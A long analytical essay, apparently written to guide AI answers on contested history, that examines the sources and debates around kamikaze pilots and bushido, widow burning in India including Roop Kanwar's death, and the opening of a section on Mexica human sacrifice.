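The modern samurai code started with the journalist Ozaki Yukio, who travelled to the United States and Europe after the government banned him from Tokyo for his political activism in 1888. According to *Reconsidering Zen, Samurai, and the Martial Arts* (Benesch, 2016), Ozaki decided that the British Empire rested on people's trust in English gentlemen, and that Japan would fail without a similar ethic. He had read that English gentlemen took their ideals from medieval knights, so in 1891 he proposed reviving the ideals of Japan's own knights under the name "bushidō". He hoped, among other things, that it would make merchants keep their agreements and stop using coarse language.

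This would have seemed odd to most Japanese a few years earlier, when the samurai had recently lost their privileges and few people missed them. But the idea caught on after Japan defeated China in 1895 and spread much further after the victory over Russia in 1905. Promoters of martial arts, sports and religions all claimed a connection to bushido. *Inventing the Way of the Samurai* (Benesch, 2014) concludes that the people who first formulated it drew far more on Victorian ideals of chivalry than on the historical samurai.

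Nitobe Inazō, a Quaker and agricultural college teacher, made the word "bushido" famous abroad. He wrote *Bushido: The Soul of Japan* in English, in California, while recovering from an illness, to answer a question a Belgian jurist had once asked him about Japanese ethics. In the opening chapter, *Bushido As an Ethical System*, Nitobe (1900) calls chivalry "a flower no less indigenous to the soil of Japan" than the cherry blossom. He wanted foreigners to see that the Japanese were not a strange people, so he looked for a Western equivalent for each of their virtues. The book became a bestseller in 1905, when readers wanted to know how Japan had beaten Russia.

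Nitobe attributed almost everything in Japan to bushido. He put a Japanese man's anger at an insult down to a samurai sense of honour, and his calm down to samurai self-control. Benesch complains that hardly any behaviour could count against such a theory. Any explanation of the pilots that relies on "the code" risks the same fault, since it would fit a pilot who flew to his death as well as one who kept turning back.

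Nitobe's book is also a poor source for the idea that samurai died gladly for a ruler. He wrote that bushido did not require anyone to "make our conscience the slave of any lord or king". Scholars in Japan mostly ignored him, and no Japanese translation appeared until 1908.

Soldiers of the 1940s learned a version of bushido closer to Inoue Tetsujirō's. Inoue, a professor of philosophy at Tokyo Imperial University, promoted a nationalist bushido centred on the emperor, which dominated the subject in Japan from about 1905 until 1945. During the war with Russia, he and his allies also won a public debate about what soldiers should do in a hopeless position. Afterwards many Japanese came to see surrender as a betrayal of samurai tradition, although Benesch says that earlier Japanese attitudes to surrender had been much like those in other countries.

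### A defence of Nitobe

Not everyone accepts that modern bushido had so little to do with the samurai. In *Nitobe Inazō's Bushido*, Christian Etzrodt (2018) compared Nitobe's treatment of eleven topics, such as honour, loyalty and courage, with 29 texts from the thirteenth to the nineteenth century. Nitobe agreed with most of the older authors on five topics and with a sizeable minority on four. Only a few shared his view of loyalty, and none shared his view of politeness. Etzrodt concludes that Nitobe, who was born in 1862, had learned a real samurai ethic as a child and described it fairly well.

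Etzrodt has a point, because showing how the modern theory arose does not by itself show that no older ethic existed. But his test was fairly easy to pass. He sorted the older authors into as many as four positions on each topic, so a description would have to be quite unusual to match none of them. He also used only texts with English translations, and translators tend to choose works that look like bushido.

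His figures on death are more useful. Going by his percentages, 11 of the 15 authors he assigns to the long peace after 1603 discussed readiness to die, compared with 4 of the 14 he counts as earlier. The earlier group includes four authors who wrote after 1603 but had seen battle. The idea of readiness to die therefore predates the Meiji era, but samurai seem to have written about it most in peacetime, when they were least likely to need it. Many of them added conditions. Several Confucian authors held that a samurai should sacrifice himself only if justice or the nation demanded it, and Nitobe also thought a samurai needed the right reason to die.

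### Sincere belief in a recent tradition

Nitobe believed that he had invented the word "bushido" and learned otherwise only shortly before he died in 1933. He also seems to have sincerely believed that the code itself was centuries old. He was very willing to explain Japanese morals to foreigners but poorly placed to do so, since he had spent about ten years abroad, wrote English more comfortably than Japanese, and often regretted how little he knew of Japanese history. He admitted this ignorance to Japanese readers but not to foreign ones, who took him for an authority.

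The historian Tsuda Sōkichi is a better test because he was a sceptic. In 1901 he harshly reviewed Nitobe's book and dismissed any meaningful link between bushido and Buddhism, especially Zen. In 1917 he still thought samurai had kept their distance from Buddhism, but he now made an exception for Zen. In the years between, Zen writers had worked hard to attach their school to the patriotic new ethic. One of them, Akiyama Goan, opened a 1907 book on the subject by remarking that the connection was very close but that few people knew its background. Benesch thinks such writers persuaded Tsuda, though he can't prove it. Tsuda may instead have changed his mind after reading more, but historical evidence for the link was scarce then and still is.

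It is harder to say whether the promoters believed what they wrote. Friday calls modern bushido a propaganda tool that the state consciously shaped, while Benesch stresses that its early theorists were relatively progressive men looking for a national identity. Each description probably fits some of the promoters.

The true age of bushido made little difference to a pilot born in 1922. It was older than he was, and his teachers had presented it as ancient. If he wrote that he would die as the samurai had died, he very likely meant it, and an emic account, one in the insiders' own terms, should report it. But an AI should not treat his sentence as evidence about samurai. It can say that pilots in 1945 had heard that the code was ancient, and separately say how old historians think it is.

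### What the student soldiers wrote

In *Kamikaze Diaries* (2006), the anthropologist Emiko Ohnuki-Tierney set out to refute the idea that the pilots died happily for the emperor. She estimates that there were about 4,000 pilots. Roughly 3,000 were "boy pilots" from a programme for very young recruits, who she says left almost no diaries. Last letters by young pilots survive, for example in the museum at Chiran, a former army air base, but military censors could read those. The other 1,000 or so pilots were university students whom the government had graduated early to draft them.

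The students left a great deal of writing. They had studied Latin and two modern languages, according to *Divine Wind*, a review by the historian Genzo Yamamoto in Christianity Today. Ohnuki-Tierney counted 1,400 books mentioned in the parts she had read of three men's diaries. The students read Plato and Aristotle as well as modern Japanese and European authors. Many were liberals, and some were radicals. She chose to study them for that reason, as the men least likely to volunteer. Her sample is a sensible one for learning why even opponents of the government flew, but it is a risky basis for conclusions about the typical pilot's views.

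According to Ohnuki-Tierney, "volunteering" often meant very little. Senior officers did not want to order men to certain death in the emperor's name, so they kept the operation formally voluntary. Typically an officer gathered his unit in a hall, lectured the men on patriotism and told the willing, or sometimes the unwilling, to step forward. Some officers blindfolded the men and asked them to raise their hands, supposedly to spare them from peer pressure, but everybody could hear the uniforms rustle. One man, Kuroda Kenjirō, decided not to volunteer but then found his name on the list, because his superior had proudly reported that the whole unit had come forward.

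Refusing could make a man's life unbearable or get him sent to the southern front, where he would probably die. The students already knew how harshly their officers could punish them. Irokawa Daikichi, a student soldier who later became a historian, recalled that officers who suspected his group of eating at nearby farms made them sit on concrete for seven hours in midwinter and hit them with a club. Officers also decided who would fly. Former soldiers said that sons of powerful families could volunteer and not be picked, and that officers often spared eldest and only sons so that they could look after their parents.

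Ohnuki-Tierney attributes the pilots' actions only partly to force. Their writings show that they could not bear to protect their own lives while their friends were giving up theirs. Ichijima Yasuo, a Christian who died in April 1945, quoted an old poem in which the cherry blossoms still on the tree are also falling blossoms. He wrote that he was willing to serve his country but did not mention the emperor. Others reasoned that they would probably die whatever they did, and might as well die as heroes.

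In late May 1945, members of an army special attack unit answered psychological questionnaires, and a third of them were still undecided about the mission. That is a surprisingly large share for men the army supposedly regarded as volunteers. The other two-thirds gave some other answer, but all of the men had reason to sound resolute on their own army's questionnaire.

Ohnuki-Tierney traces the duty to die rather than surrender to a military code of 1872, which made surrender punishable by death. This is more than thirty years before the debate Benesch describes. The two writers may be talking about different things, since a written penalty can exist long before the public believes in it. Both dates come after the end of samurai government.

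### What her critics found

The title *Kamikaze Diaries* is misleading, because only three of the book's seven main writers were special attack pilots, according to a review on the website Kamikaze Images. Yamamoto gives the same number and says that two of the others were pilots who were shot down on ordinary scouting and bombing flights, and two were army officers who died in China.

The three special attack pilots were Sasaki Hachirō, Hayashi Ichizō and Nakao Takenori. Sasaki and Nakao wrote almost all of their material in the book before they entered the military, let alone the special attack forces. It shows how two thoughtful students regarded the war and the prospect of death, but not how they felt once an officer had put them on the list. Ohnuki-Tierney argues that the diaries refute the stereotype of happy pilots, but one of the two men she names as rejecting the emperor's ideology,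 Hayashi Tadao, was not a special attack pilot.

The dispute about military academies shows how repeating a claim can broaden it. Ohnuki-Tierney writes that no academy-trained officer volunteered as a pilot when the operation began in October 1944. An endorsement on her book's back cover extends this to all of the Second World War. But Kamikaze Images cites a memorial association's records of about 160 Naval Academy graduates and about 180 Army Air Academy graduates who died in special attacks. If there were about 4,000 pilots, that is roughly one in twelve.

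Those 340 deaths prove that career officers flew the missions, so the endorsement on the cover is misleading because it gives no hint of this. But the deaths don't prove that these 340 Naval Academy graduates volunteered. Seki Yukio, who led the first squadron, was an academy graduate, and in the best-known account his superior asked him to do it.

Two of Ohnuki-Tierney's factual claims also need correcting. She writes that no Naval Academy graduate above the rank of lieutenant went on a special attack mission, but Lieutenant Commander Nonaka Gorō, who graduated in 1933, led one in March 1945. She also writes that none of the weapons had a means of returning to base. That was true of the human torpedoes and the rocket gliders, but ordinary aircraft often came back because of bad weather, engine trouble or failure to find a target. Seki's squadron returned four times before its final attack.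 She herself describes a pilot who kept coming back until somebody shot him after his ninth flight.

Her most vivid scene also has a problem. In a 1995 letter, written when he was 86, Kasuga Takeo described men smashing windows, cursing and weeping on the night before their final flights. He had looked after pilots' meals and rooms at the Tsuchiura air base, but according to Kamikaze Images, no special attack pilots made their final sortie from there. Perhaps Kasuga saw farewell parties for men about to move to another base, or combined separate memories. His letter is still evidence of how desperate some of the men were, but a careful answer would not present it as an account of the pilots' last night.

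### Hayashi Ichizō's two statements

Hayashi Ichizō's writings are the most useful in the book because they cover the weeks before and after he joined a special attack squadron on 22 February 1945. He came from a Christian home and was very close to his mother. He kept his diary at Wonsan, in Korea, from January to March that year, and took off on his final flight towards Okinawa on 12 April.

In a last letter from Wonsan, one kamikaze pilot told his mother that he was happy to go on a special attack mission and would do a splendid job of sinking an enemy aircraft carrier. He also said he read the Bible every day and would sing a hymn as he dived. But elsewhere he wrote, "I cannot say that the wish to die for the emperor is genuine", and added that others had decided it for him.

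A writer could quote Hayashi accurately and still make him look like a fanatic, by using only the letter, or like a victim, by using only the other passage. The two statements don't contradict each other, though perhaps the private doubt was real and the cheerful letter was only meant to comfort his mother. He could have been willing to go, and even proud of it, without wanting to die for the emperor. He might have been thinking of his country or his friends, or he might have decided to face an unavoidable death well.

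The samurai explanation also fits him poorly. Someone who knew only that he had died in a suicide attack would probably not have guessed about the hymn.

### From fanatics to unwilling victims

Sir Hugh Cortazzi, a former British ambassador to Japan, reviewed the same book, *Kamikaze Diaries*, for the Japan Society in London. His review is humane and rightly rejects the comparison with terrorists who attack civilians. It also shows how quickly a correction can become an oversimplification. Cortazzi writes of young men "forced to carry out suicidal attacks" and of the brainwashing of the young. He repeats the statement about academy officers as fact, and he attributes the selections to six special attack pilots, although only three of the writers were.

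Cortazzi reports an opposing view from the scholar Ivan Morris, who wrote in a 1975 book that the pilots of the early operations in the Philippines and Taiwan were true volunteers. Cortazzi finds the evidence weak, and he may be right. But he also brings up Morris's friendship with the nationalist novelist Mishima Yukio, which has no bearing on whether the pilots volunteered. Part of the disagreement may be about dates. Morris was writing about the first months, whereas much of Ohnuki-Tierney's evidence about life in the special attack units comes from the spring of 1945, when Japan was plainly losing and officers had many more places to fill.

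Describing the pilots as unwilling victims is kinder than describing them as fanatics, and it is better supported by evidence. It can still be a caricature, because it treats the pilots as only following orders, with no reasons of their own. Three diarists from the group least likely to volunteer can't represent 4,000 pilots, most of whom were boys with much less education.

Yamamoto makes the subtler criticism that Ohnuki-Tierney treats the students as thinking for themselves only when they opposed the state. He says she takes their liberal writing as a sign of enlightenment, and any value they found in dying for their country as a sign that they had given in to propaganda. He accepts that the students had very little freedom and deserve sympathy, but he thinks they suffered because they saw something good on both sides of an old argument about what a person owes to society. Sasaki, for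 example, criticised Japan's aggression and expected the country to lose, but hoped his death would help a new Japan rise from the ashes.

Sasaki's belief about what his death could achieve was his reason for acting, even if an outsider thinks he was wrong. An AI that replaces that reason with "indoctrination" is no longer explaining why he acted. It can still use the word if it labels it as an observer's judgement.

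Interviews with survivors provide another check, and M. G. Sheftall's *Blossoms in the Wind* (2005) collects the stories of surviving pilots, among others. An interviewer can question survivors, which isn't possible with a diary, and can include men who weren't university graduates. But the survivors were speaking about sixty years later, after Japan had lost the war and public opinion about it had changed, and none of them had completed a mission. Their memories are good evidence that the pilots differed from one another, but weaker evidence of what a given pilot felt on a given morning in 1945.

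### A sample answer

Suppose someone who has just watched a war film asks why kamikaze pilots agreed to fly their missions. The author, not a model, wrote the reply below, and the numbers are only for reference in the notes that follow.

About 4,000 Japanese pilots served in the special attack units, which killed thousands of Allied sailors in 1944 and 1945. Officers usually asked for volunteers in front of the whole unit, and refusing could bring punishment, so nobody knows how many freely chose to go. Some pilots wrote that they wanted to serve their country, that they could not stay safe while friends died, or that they expected to die anyway. Hayashi Ichizō, a Christian student, told his mother he was happy to go, but wrote elsewhere that he could not honestly say he wished to die for the emperor. The pilots' officers quoted an old samurai saying that the warrior's way is to die, but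 historians such as Oleg Benesch think the code of dying for the emperor took shape only around 1900. Most of the pilots were younger than Hayashi and left few diaries, so historians know less about why they went.

| Sentence | Label | Reason for the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Etic | An observer can check the numbers without asking the pilots what they thought. |
| 2 | Etic, partly disputed | Witnesses describe the procedure. Morris and Ohnuki-Tierney disagree about how free the choice was. |
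| 3 | Emic | These are reasons from the pilots' own writings. "Some" is necessary because nearly all of the writers were students. |
| 4 | Emic | It reports one named man and keeps both of his statements. |
| 5 | Emic, but the officers' view | The saying is a real samurai's. Quoting it doesn't show that the pilots believed it. |
| 6 | Etic, partly disputed | Benesch and Friday date the emperor-centred code to modern times. Etzrodt finds more continuity with older samurai ethics. |
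| 7 | Etic | It tells the reader whose reasons are missing. |

The word "freely" in the second sentence caused the most trouble. Removing it would suggest that nobody knows who stepped forward, when in many units everyone did. But the word relies on an outsider's idea of free choice, and a student who felt he owed it to his friends to take the same risk might not have thought of his decision in those terms.

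## Widow burning in India

In Sanskrit, *sati* means "virtuous woman", and Hindus also use it for a wife who dies on her husband's funeral pyre. Hardgrave (1998), in *The Representation of Sati*, explains that Europeans mistook the word for the name of the rite and spelled it "suttee". A Hindu could say a widow became a sati, while English speakers say she committed sati, as people commit suicide or murder. The Sanskrit law books call the rite *sahagamana* ("going with") or *anumarana* ("dying after"), among other terms, according to Brick, in *The Dharmasastric debate on widow-burning*. The usual English alternative, "widow burning", isn't neutral either, because it suggests that other people do this to the widow. Often they did, but in most cases nobody can now tell, because the widows left almost no accounts of their own.

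### What Sanskrit authors argued

Hinduism is older than widow burning. The Vedas, its earliest scriptures, never clearly mention the practice, and neither does the law book of Manu. The Indian scholar P. V. Kane collected the evidence in *Satī*, a chapter of his history of Hindu law. Greeks who came with Alexander the Great reported widow burning among one people in the Punjab, and said it was meant to deter wives from poisoning their husbands. An inscription of 510 CE records the death of a warrior's wife on his pyre. Kane thinks the practice began among kings and warriors and reached Brahmins, the priestly caste, much later.

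Only two of the surviving early law codes mention widow burning, and Brick thinks they are probably the two youngest. Both let a widow choose between burning and a life of celibacy. One promises that she will live in heaven for 35 million years, one for each hair on the human body, and will pull her husband up with her as a snake-catcher pulls a snake from its hole. But other passages forbid Brahmin widows to burn themselves, and one says that a Brahmin woman who does so "leads neither herself nor her husband to heaven". Brick infers that the Brahmins who wrote these rules accepted the custom in other castes but objected to it in their own. Over the following centuries, most Brahmins who wrote such rules came to accept it for everyone.

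The commentator Medhatithi, who wrote around the ninth century, compared widow burning to a ritual in the Vedas for killing an enemy by magic. He argued that performing the ritual is wrong even though scripture explains how to do it. He also cited a Vedic rule that nobody should leave this world before the end of their natural lifespan. The *Mitakshara*, a very influential commentary from around 1100, replied that the magic is wrong because it injures somebody else, whereas the widow only wants heaven. It took the Vedic rule to mean that people should not throw away their lives for heaven when they could seek the greater bliss of union with the absolute. Kane calls this "special pleading". The *Mitakshara* also recommended burning to widows of every caste unless they were pregnant or had small children.

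Hindus were arguing against widow burning about a thousand years before the British banned it. An AI that presents the dispute as Hindu tradition against Western conscience would leave out Medhatithi, and the poet Bana, who condemned the practice in the seventh century.

### The official counts

In 1815, British officials began to count widow burnings each year in the Bengal Presidency, the largest of the three provinces of British India. They recorded 378 deaths that year, 839 in 1818, 575 in 1823 and 463 in 1828. The total from 1815 to 1828 was about 8,100, or roughly 580 a year. The presidency had about 50 million people, so a little more than one person in 100,000 died this way each year.

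Comparing burnings with the number of new widows is more informative, since only widows were at risk. Yang (1987), in *The Many Faces Of Sati In The Early Nineteenth Century*, starts from an official estimate that 1.5 million people died in the presidency in 1824 and that 250,000 Hindu women became widows. About 600 of these widows, or 0.2 percent, burned. For Hughli, a district near Calcutta with one of the highest rates, Yang estimates 11,265 new widows in 1822. The returns list 79 burnings there, or 0.7 percent. His estimate counts every man over 15 who died as a married Hindu, so the true share was probably higher. If only half of these men left a Hindu widow, it would be 1.4 percent.

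The counts are unreliable. Police were supposed to attend every burning, but EBSCO's *British Abolish Suttee in India* reports that in fifteen districts they attended only 255 of the 335 recorded in 1824. Families could also burn a widow without reporting it. In *Bentinck's Minute on Sati*, written in November 1829, the governor-general, Lord William Bentinck, noted that the 1828 figure was 54 lower than the previous year's and suspected that police had understated it because they knew their superiors disliked the practice. The sharp rise between 1815 and 1818 is also hard to interpret, because cholera broke out in those years and officials may have been getting better at counting. But even if officials missed half of the deaths, more than 99 percent of new widows in the presidency were not burned.

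An average can still mislead, because it doesn't show differences between families or regions. Yang suspects that the practice was a tradition only in certain lineages, and a widow who had married into one may have faced a strong expectation to follow it. Bengal accounted for over 90 percent of the recorded cases in the three British provinces.

The returns also contradict the popular picture of a beautiful young bride from a noble family. Of the 575 women who died in 1823, 51 percent were Sudras, the lowest of the four broad classes of Hindu society, and 41 percent were Brahmins. Brahmins were a small minority of the population, so their widows still died this way at a far higher rate than other widows. Almost half of the women in a typical year were 50 or older. In 1818, 123 were 70 or older, and only 98 were 25 or younger.

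Yang concludes that for many widows the rite was a kind of suicide near the end of life that promised "deliverance" from misery. In Hughli in 1822, 41 of the 79 dead husbands had been poor, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because most people in Bengal were poor and older women were more likely to lose their husbands. Poverty may well have driven some of these women to the pyre, but Yang inferred the motive from their circumstances, much as Harris did with the Brazilian children who wore one shoe.

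Inheritance may also have motivated relatives. Bengal's law gave a widow limited rights in her husband's estate, so his family gained if she died. Yet the Center for History and New Media points out that Yang found burnings among families with little to inherit. In the University of Michigan's *The study of widows under Hindu law in India* (2023), Brick says that high-caste widows had to choose between burning and a harsh life of deprivation and exclusion, and that their growing property rights played a decisive part in limiting them to those options. He is explaining why jurists wanted strict control over widows, which may have little to do with why a poor family in Hughli lit a pyre.

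### A form with no space for her reasons

Before the British banned widow burning, they regulated it. From 1813 they allowed it if the widow was willing, and ordered the police to stop it if she was unwilling, drugged, pregnant or a child. The yearly returns had columns for the widow's name, age and caste, her husband's caste, the date and the police district. Officials mostly used a final column for remarks to note breaches of the rules, and they did not have to record why the widow wanted to die.

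The cultural historian Lata Mani argues in *Contentious Traditions* that the women who burned were marginal to the debate over whether to ban widow burning. Officials, missionaries and Indian reformers argued about what Hindu tradition really was and how far a colonial government should interfere with it. She says in an earlier essay, *Multiple Mediations*, that even eyewitnesses tended to leave out signs that a widow had struggled or bargained.

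The wording of the ban supports her. The regulation of December 1829 opens by calling the practice "revolting to the feelings of human nature" but immediately turns to scripture, stating that Hinduism nowhere commands widow burning and prefers that a widow live in "purity and retirement". Opponents of the ban also argued from scripture. Their petition, in which men spoke for the widows, said that widows burned "of their own accord and pleasure". In his minute, Bentinck weighed the lives of hundreds of women against the safety of the British empire in India, and promised to show that he had "yielded" nothing to feeling.

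Widows were "marginal" to the debate, but some opponents of the practice did express concern for them. Bentinck also wrote that he would feel guilty of something close to "multiplied murder" if he hesitated. The Bengali reformer Rammohan Roy, who had campaigned against the practice for years, based much of his case on scripture but also described the insults and distress that drove widows to it. Mani's evidence covers the arguments people made in public, and a reformer who cared about widows had good reason to quote scripture if his audience valued it.

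The literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak makes a related argument in her 1988 essay *Can the Subaltern Speak?* "Subaltern" is her term for people so far from power that nobody in a position to act will hear them. She summarizes the British side of the colonial debate as "White men are saving brown women from brown men", and the reply of the men who defended the custom as "The women actually wanted to die". Neither statement comes from a widow, and each makes the other sound more plausible.

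Spivak's essay ends with a woman who did try to leave a message. Bhubaneswari Bhaduri, a teenager in Calcutta, killed herself in 1926. She waited until she was menstruating so that nobody could blame her death on an illicit pregnancy. Almost ten years later, it emerged that she had belonged to an armed independence group and had been unable to carry out an assassination. Spivak connects the timing with a rule that forbade a menstruating widow to burn until she had bathed on the fourth day. When Spivak asked Bhaduri's relatives about the death, they still thought the cause was a love affair. Spivak concluded that the subaltern cannot speak, though she later called that remark inadvisable. The story shows a failure of listeners, since Bhaduri had done what she could to rule out the wrong explanation. Spivak's reading of the death is also an inference, although a much better informed one.

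### Replies to Mani, and the missionaries' numbers

Dwyer, who reviewed *Contentious Traditions* for Times Higher Education, admired the research but wanted a chapter on the practice itself. The complaint is fair, since the book criticises others for overlooking the widows. Another reviewer, Satya, argues in *The Question is Not, 'Can the Subaltern speak?'* that Mani does show the widow's suffering and her power to act, and that the real question is whether anyone can hear her. Yang, who complained that scholars had neglected the "human face" of the practice, partly answers that question. He used the same returns to recover hundreds of women's ages and castes, and some of their names, but could not recover what they thought.

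The historian Tanika Sarkar disagrees with the argument's bleaker implication that the colonial debate did nothing for women. Sarkar (2012) points out that the rules of 1813 made a burning lawful only if the widow consented. Neither the officials nor the Brahmin experts who advised them intended to give women rights. Yet the rule gave the widow's decision legal weight, and Sarkar argues that over a long period this led to "something like rights". Bentinck, however, reported a general opinion that regulation had lent the practice "a sort of sanction". Both could be right, since a magistrate who allowed a burning because the widow consented was recognising her will and also approving her death.

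Some historians think missionaries made the practice look far more common than it was. According to a description of a book by Meenakshi Jain, only a minuscule number of widows ever burned, and evangelicals and Baptists exaggerated the frequency because they wanted to Christianize India. Mani's research offers some support, since she found that missionaries expressed horror mainly in fundraising material for the British public.

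The Baptist missionary William Carey reported 438 burnings within 30 miles of Calcutta in 1803, a figure that can be roughly checked. According to Yang, the official returns for 1815 to 1821 show yearly averages of 94 for Hughli, 66 for Burdwan, 61 for Nadia and 41 for the suburbs of Calcutta, or 262 in all. The areas don't match and more than a decade separates the counts, but Carey's figure does look high. It isn't wildly high, though, and the official returns missed some deaths. The worse distortion was probably letting readers in Britain assume that the district with the most burnings was typical of India. The government avoided this mistake when it banned the practice, writing in its regulation that the "vast majority" of Hindus did not observe it.

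Major (2003), in *'Pious Flames'*, finds that early modern travellers mostly explained widow burning by social causes and disagreed about what they saw, whereas outsiders writing in the eighteenth century increasingly treated it as an expression of Hindu religion. Reviews in History's *Sovereignty and Social Reform in India* notes that some of the travellers praised the widows for their devotion. A model that has read these accounts will have seen many confident explanations, but very few from people who had asked a widow about the practice.

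### The death of Roop Kanwar

On 4 September 1987, Roop Kanwar burned to death on her husband's pyre in Deorala, a village in the state of Rajasthan. She was about 18 and had been married for eight months. Thirteen days later, an estimated 300,000 people attended a ceremony in her honour.

Rajasthan banned the practice again within a month, and India's parliament passed a national law, the Commission of Sati (Prevention) Act, in December. Its preamble copies the opening of Bentinck's regulation. Anyone who helps a widow burn can be sentenced to life imprisonment or death, and anyone who glorifies a burning faces one to seven years in prison. The law also punishes a woman who attempts sati. Mani objected that this treats the victim as an offender, although the law requires courts to consider the circumstances of her decision.

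Liberal newspapers called the death a relic of barbarism. Defenders of the practice replied that Westernised city people could never understand it. The political psychologist Ashis Nandy condemned present-day burnings but was angrier with the liberals, whom he accused of despising ordinary Indians. He believed that the rite had once been rare and meaningful, and that modern conditions had produced the surge in colonial Bengal. He thought a genuine sati was almost impossible today but that the myth still deserved respect. He also asked why this death had caused such an outcry when other Indian women died violently every day.

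Feminists saw Roop Kanwar's death in Deorala as part of the general subordination of women and didn't accept that it was especially traditional. Madhu Kishwar and Ruth Vanita, writing in the women's magazine *Manushi*, found that the village had electricity, tap water and 70 percent literacy. Kanwar had gone to school in a city, her husband had a science degree and her father-in-law was a teacher. Mani adds that Nandy kept the colonial habit of contrasting a glorious past with a degraded present.

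The historian Veena Oldenburg went further, and wrote that she found no evidence that an institution of "authentic" sati had ever existed. Menski (1998), a specialist in Hindu law, mostly sides with Nandy in *Sati*, a review of the book in which Oldenburg and Nandy clashed. He thinks that some widows may have wanted to follow their husbands because they believed marriage outlasts death, and that scholars who rule this out are denying that those women could think for themselves. Yet he has no doubt that Roop Kanwar was murdered, and he complains that Nandy never explains what respect for the myth would involve.

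Nandy's distinction between the myth and the practice is coherent, since people can revere a story without wanting anyone to reenact it. But his idea of an "authentic" sati is very difficult to test, because a historian would need to know what the widow wanted, and the sources don't record that.

Everyone in this dispute except Menski was Indian, so asking what insiders think could not settle it. Mani describes an American acupuncturist who asked her how she understood widow burning, then said that living in the West had probably changed her ideas and wondered aloud what women in India felt about it. By his reasoning, she would no longer count as Indian if she agreed with him.

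The courts did not establish what happened either. According to National Herald's *Roop Kanwar sati case*, a court in Sikar acquitted the accused in October 1996 for lack of evidence. In 2004 a special court acquitted eleven people of glorifying the death. Business Recorder reports that the court reasoned they could not have glorified a sati because nobody had proved the death was one. NDTV reported that another eight people, accused of parading Roop Kanwar's photograph on a truck in 1988, were acquitted in October 2024, when the court gave them the benefit of the doubt. The prosecutors' failure to prove their cases does not show that she went willingly.

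### What "voluntary" can mean

Reports of the 2024 acquittals disagree about how Roop Kanwar died in 1987. NDTV, relying on a defence lawyer, reports that she "burnt herself alive". PUCL's *Joint statement by women's organisations in the matter of acquittal of accused* (2024) says she was "forced" onto the pyre. National Herald, the most careful of the three, writes that she "is said to have" sat on it.

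Almost everyone who described her death had something at stake. Her husband's relatives risked prosecution if she had been unwilling. Her brother's wife told Outlook India, in *Celebrating A Death*, that their family worships her every year and that the community respects them for having produced a sati. The women's organisations that had campaigned on the case for decades had much less to lose than someone on trial for murder, but they too had a settled view of what had happened.

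The same problem affects the colonial records. After 1813, a burning was legal only if the widow was willing, so relatives had a reason to tell the police that she was. They may also have believed an old text's promise that her death would purify her mother's, father's and husband's families. Kane's claim that neither priests nor men in general imposed the practice on unwilling women is far too sweeping. In the seventeenth century, the French traveller François Bernier watched Brahmins in Lahore tie the hands and feet of a weeping widow who looked about twelve.

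Evidence that a widow chose to burn is stronger when it comes from people who opposed her decision. Kane cites an inscription from 1057 about Dekabbe, a Sudra woman in southern India, who burned herself although her parents strongly objected. Her parents put up the stone themselves. They may have wanted to clear themselves of blame or share in her honour, but their statement that she acted against their wishes is still better evidence of a decision than a claim by a husband's heirs that she went gladly.

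Even if a report is accurate, "voluntary" can mean several things:

- Nobody held, tied or drugged her. A bystander could have seen most of this.
- She said yes when someone asked. The colonial police were supposed to check this, often in front of a crowd that had come to watch her die.
- She had another life that she could bear to live. Brick's high-caste widows often did not. Menski believes that most Hindu widows remarried, though he offers this as something that research would confirm.
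- She would still have chosen it if she had grown up with other ideas about wives. Nobody can test this, and few of anyone's decisions would pass.

When a defender calls a burning voluntary and a critic denies it, they may agree about the facts but mean different kinds of consent on this list. Japanese officers who asked their pilots to step forward obtained the second kind without the third. Consent can also change. One Sanskrit text sets a penance for a widow who resolves to burn and turns back at the last moment, so its author must have expected some women to change their minds and live. This is one reason Mani thinks the choice between "coerced" and "consenting" is too crude. A woman could bargain, delay, agree and then resist, and a record that allows only "willing" or "unwilling" would leave out most of what she did.

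The laws of 1829 and 1987 avoid the problem of deciding what a widow wants by making it a crime to help her burn whether or not she wants to. If a user asks whether burning a widow was wrong, an AI can likewise say yes without first deciding what she wanted, under the same exception for human rights violations that the Model Spec makes for slavery.

### Writing about a widow who left no account

An AI should answer a user who asks why widows burned, because much of the explanation is known. The texts promised heaven, families gained honour and sometimes property, and a high-caste widow's life could be miserable. The difficulty comes when a writer presents these reasons as a widow's own thoughts.

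The sentence "Hindu widows burned themselves because they believed they would join their husbands in heaven" sounds sympathetic and may be true of some widows. But it makes a rare act sound normal, assumes that the women believed what a text promised, and implies that none were forced. An AI could more accurately say, "A small minority of Hindu widows burned on their husbands' pyres. Some religious texts promised them heaven for it, and others condemned it. Some women were forced, and hardly any left a record of their own reasons."

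Menski describes fieldwork by Lindsey Harlan among Rajput women in Rajasthan, some of whom revere satis as models of selflessness but do not follow their example. A model should quote such women if it can. Their words are good evidence of what the ideal means to them, but can't establish why someone else died two centuries earlier.

Yang found a widow named Khooshaulee in the returns for 1821. She lived in the Shahabad district of Bihar, was 80 years old, and burned herself with her husband's clothes 20 years after he died. She may have been ill, poor, or tired of depending on relatives, or she may have wanted to do it ever since he died. A model can offer these as possibilities and say that the officials recorded her age and the clothes but not her reasons.

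## Human sacrifice among the Mexica

The Mexica were the people of Tenochtitlan, an island city whose ruins lie under the centre of Mexico City. When the Spaniard Hernán Cortés landed on the coast in 1519, they and two allied cities were collecting tribute from much of central Mexico. Most people now call them the Aztecs, though that name often includes other Nahuas, the speakers of Nahuatl. The Mexica killed people as offerings to their gods, usually by cutting out the heart at the top of a temple-pyramid, and they ate parts of some of the bodies. Their enemies the Tlaxcalans, who helped Cortés take the city in 1521, did the same.

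Archaeologists have dug up the remains of some of the people the Mexica sacrificed, including hundreds of skulls found in Mexico City since 2015. In the popular account, the Mexica killed tens of thousands of people at a time and did little else. No official counted the sacrifices the way the British counted widow burnings in Bengal, so the numbers come from writers who often had reasons to exaggerate, and several fail a simple arithmetic check.

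### Conquerors, friars and Nahua writers

The Spanish conquerors wrote the first accounts of Mexica sacrifice. Bernard Ortiz de Montellano points out in *Aztec Cannibalism* (*Science*, 1978) that Cortés told his king about the sacrifices in July 1519, before he had set out for Tenochtitlan. Cortés had heard about them from the Mexica's enemies through two interpreters, one translating Nahuatl into Maya and the other Maya into Spanish. He also needed to justify conquering people who had not yet made any hostile move. He accused them of sodomy as well, which their own laws could punish with death.

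Some of the conquerors were eyewitnesses, though. Michael Harner, in *The ecological basis for Aztec sacrifice* (1977), quotes the soldier Bernal Díaz del Castillo. During the siege of the city, Díaz watched from a distance as the Mexica led captured Spaniards up the temple steps and killed them. He wrote this down some 40 years later, but he is unlikely to have invented the deaths of his own comrades.

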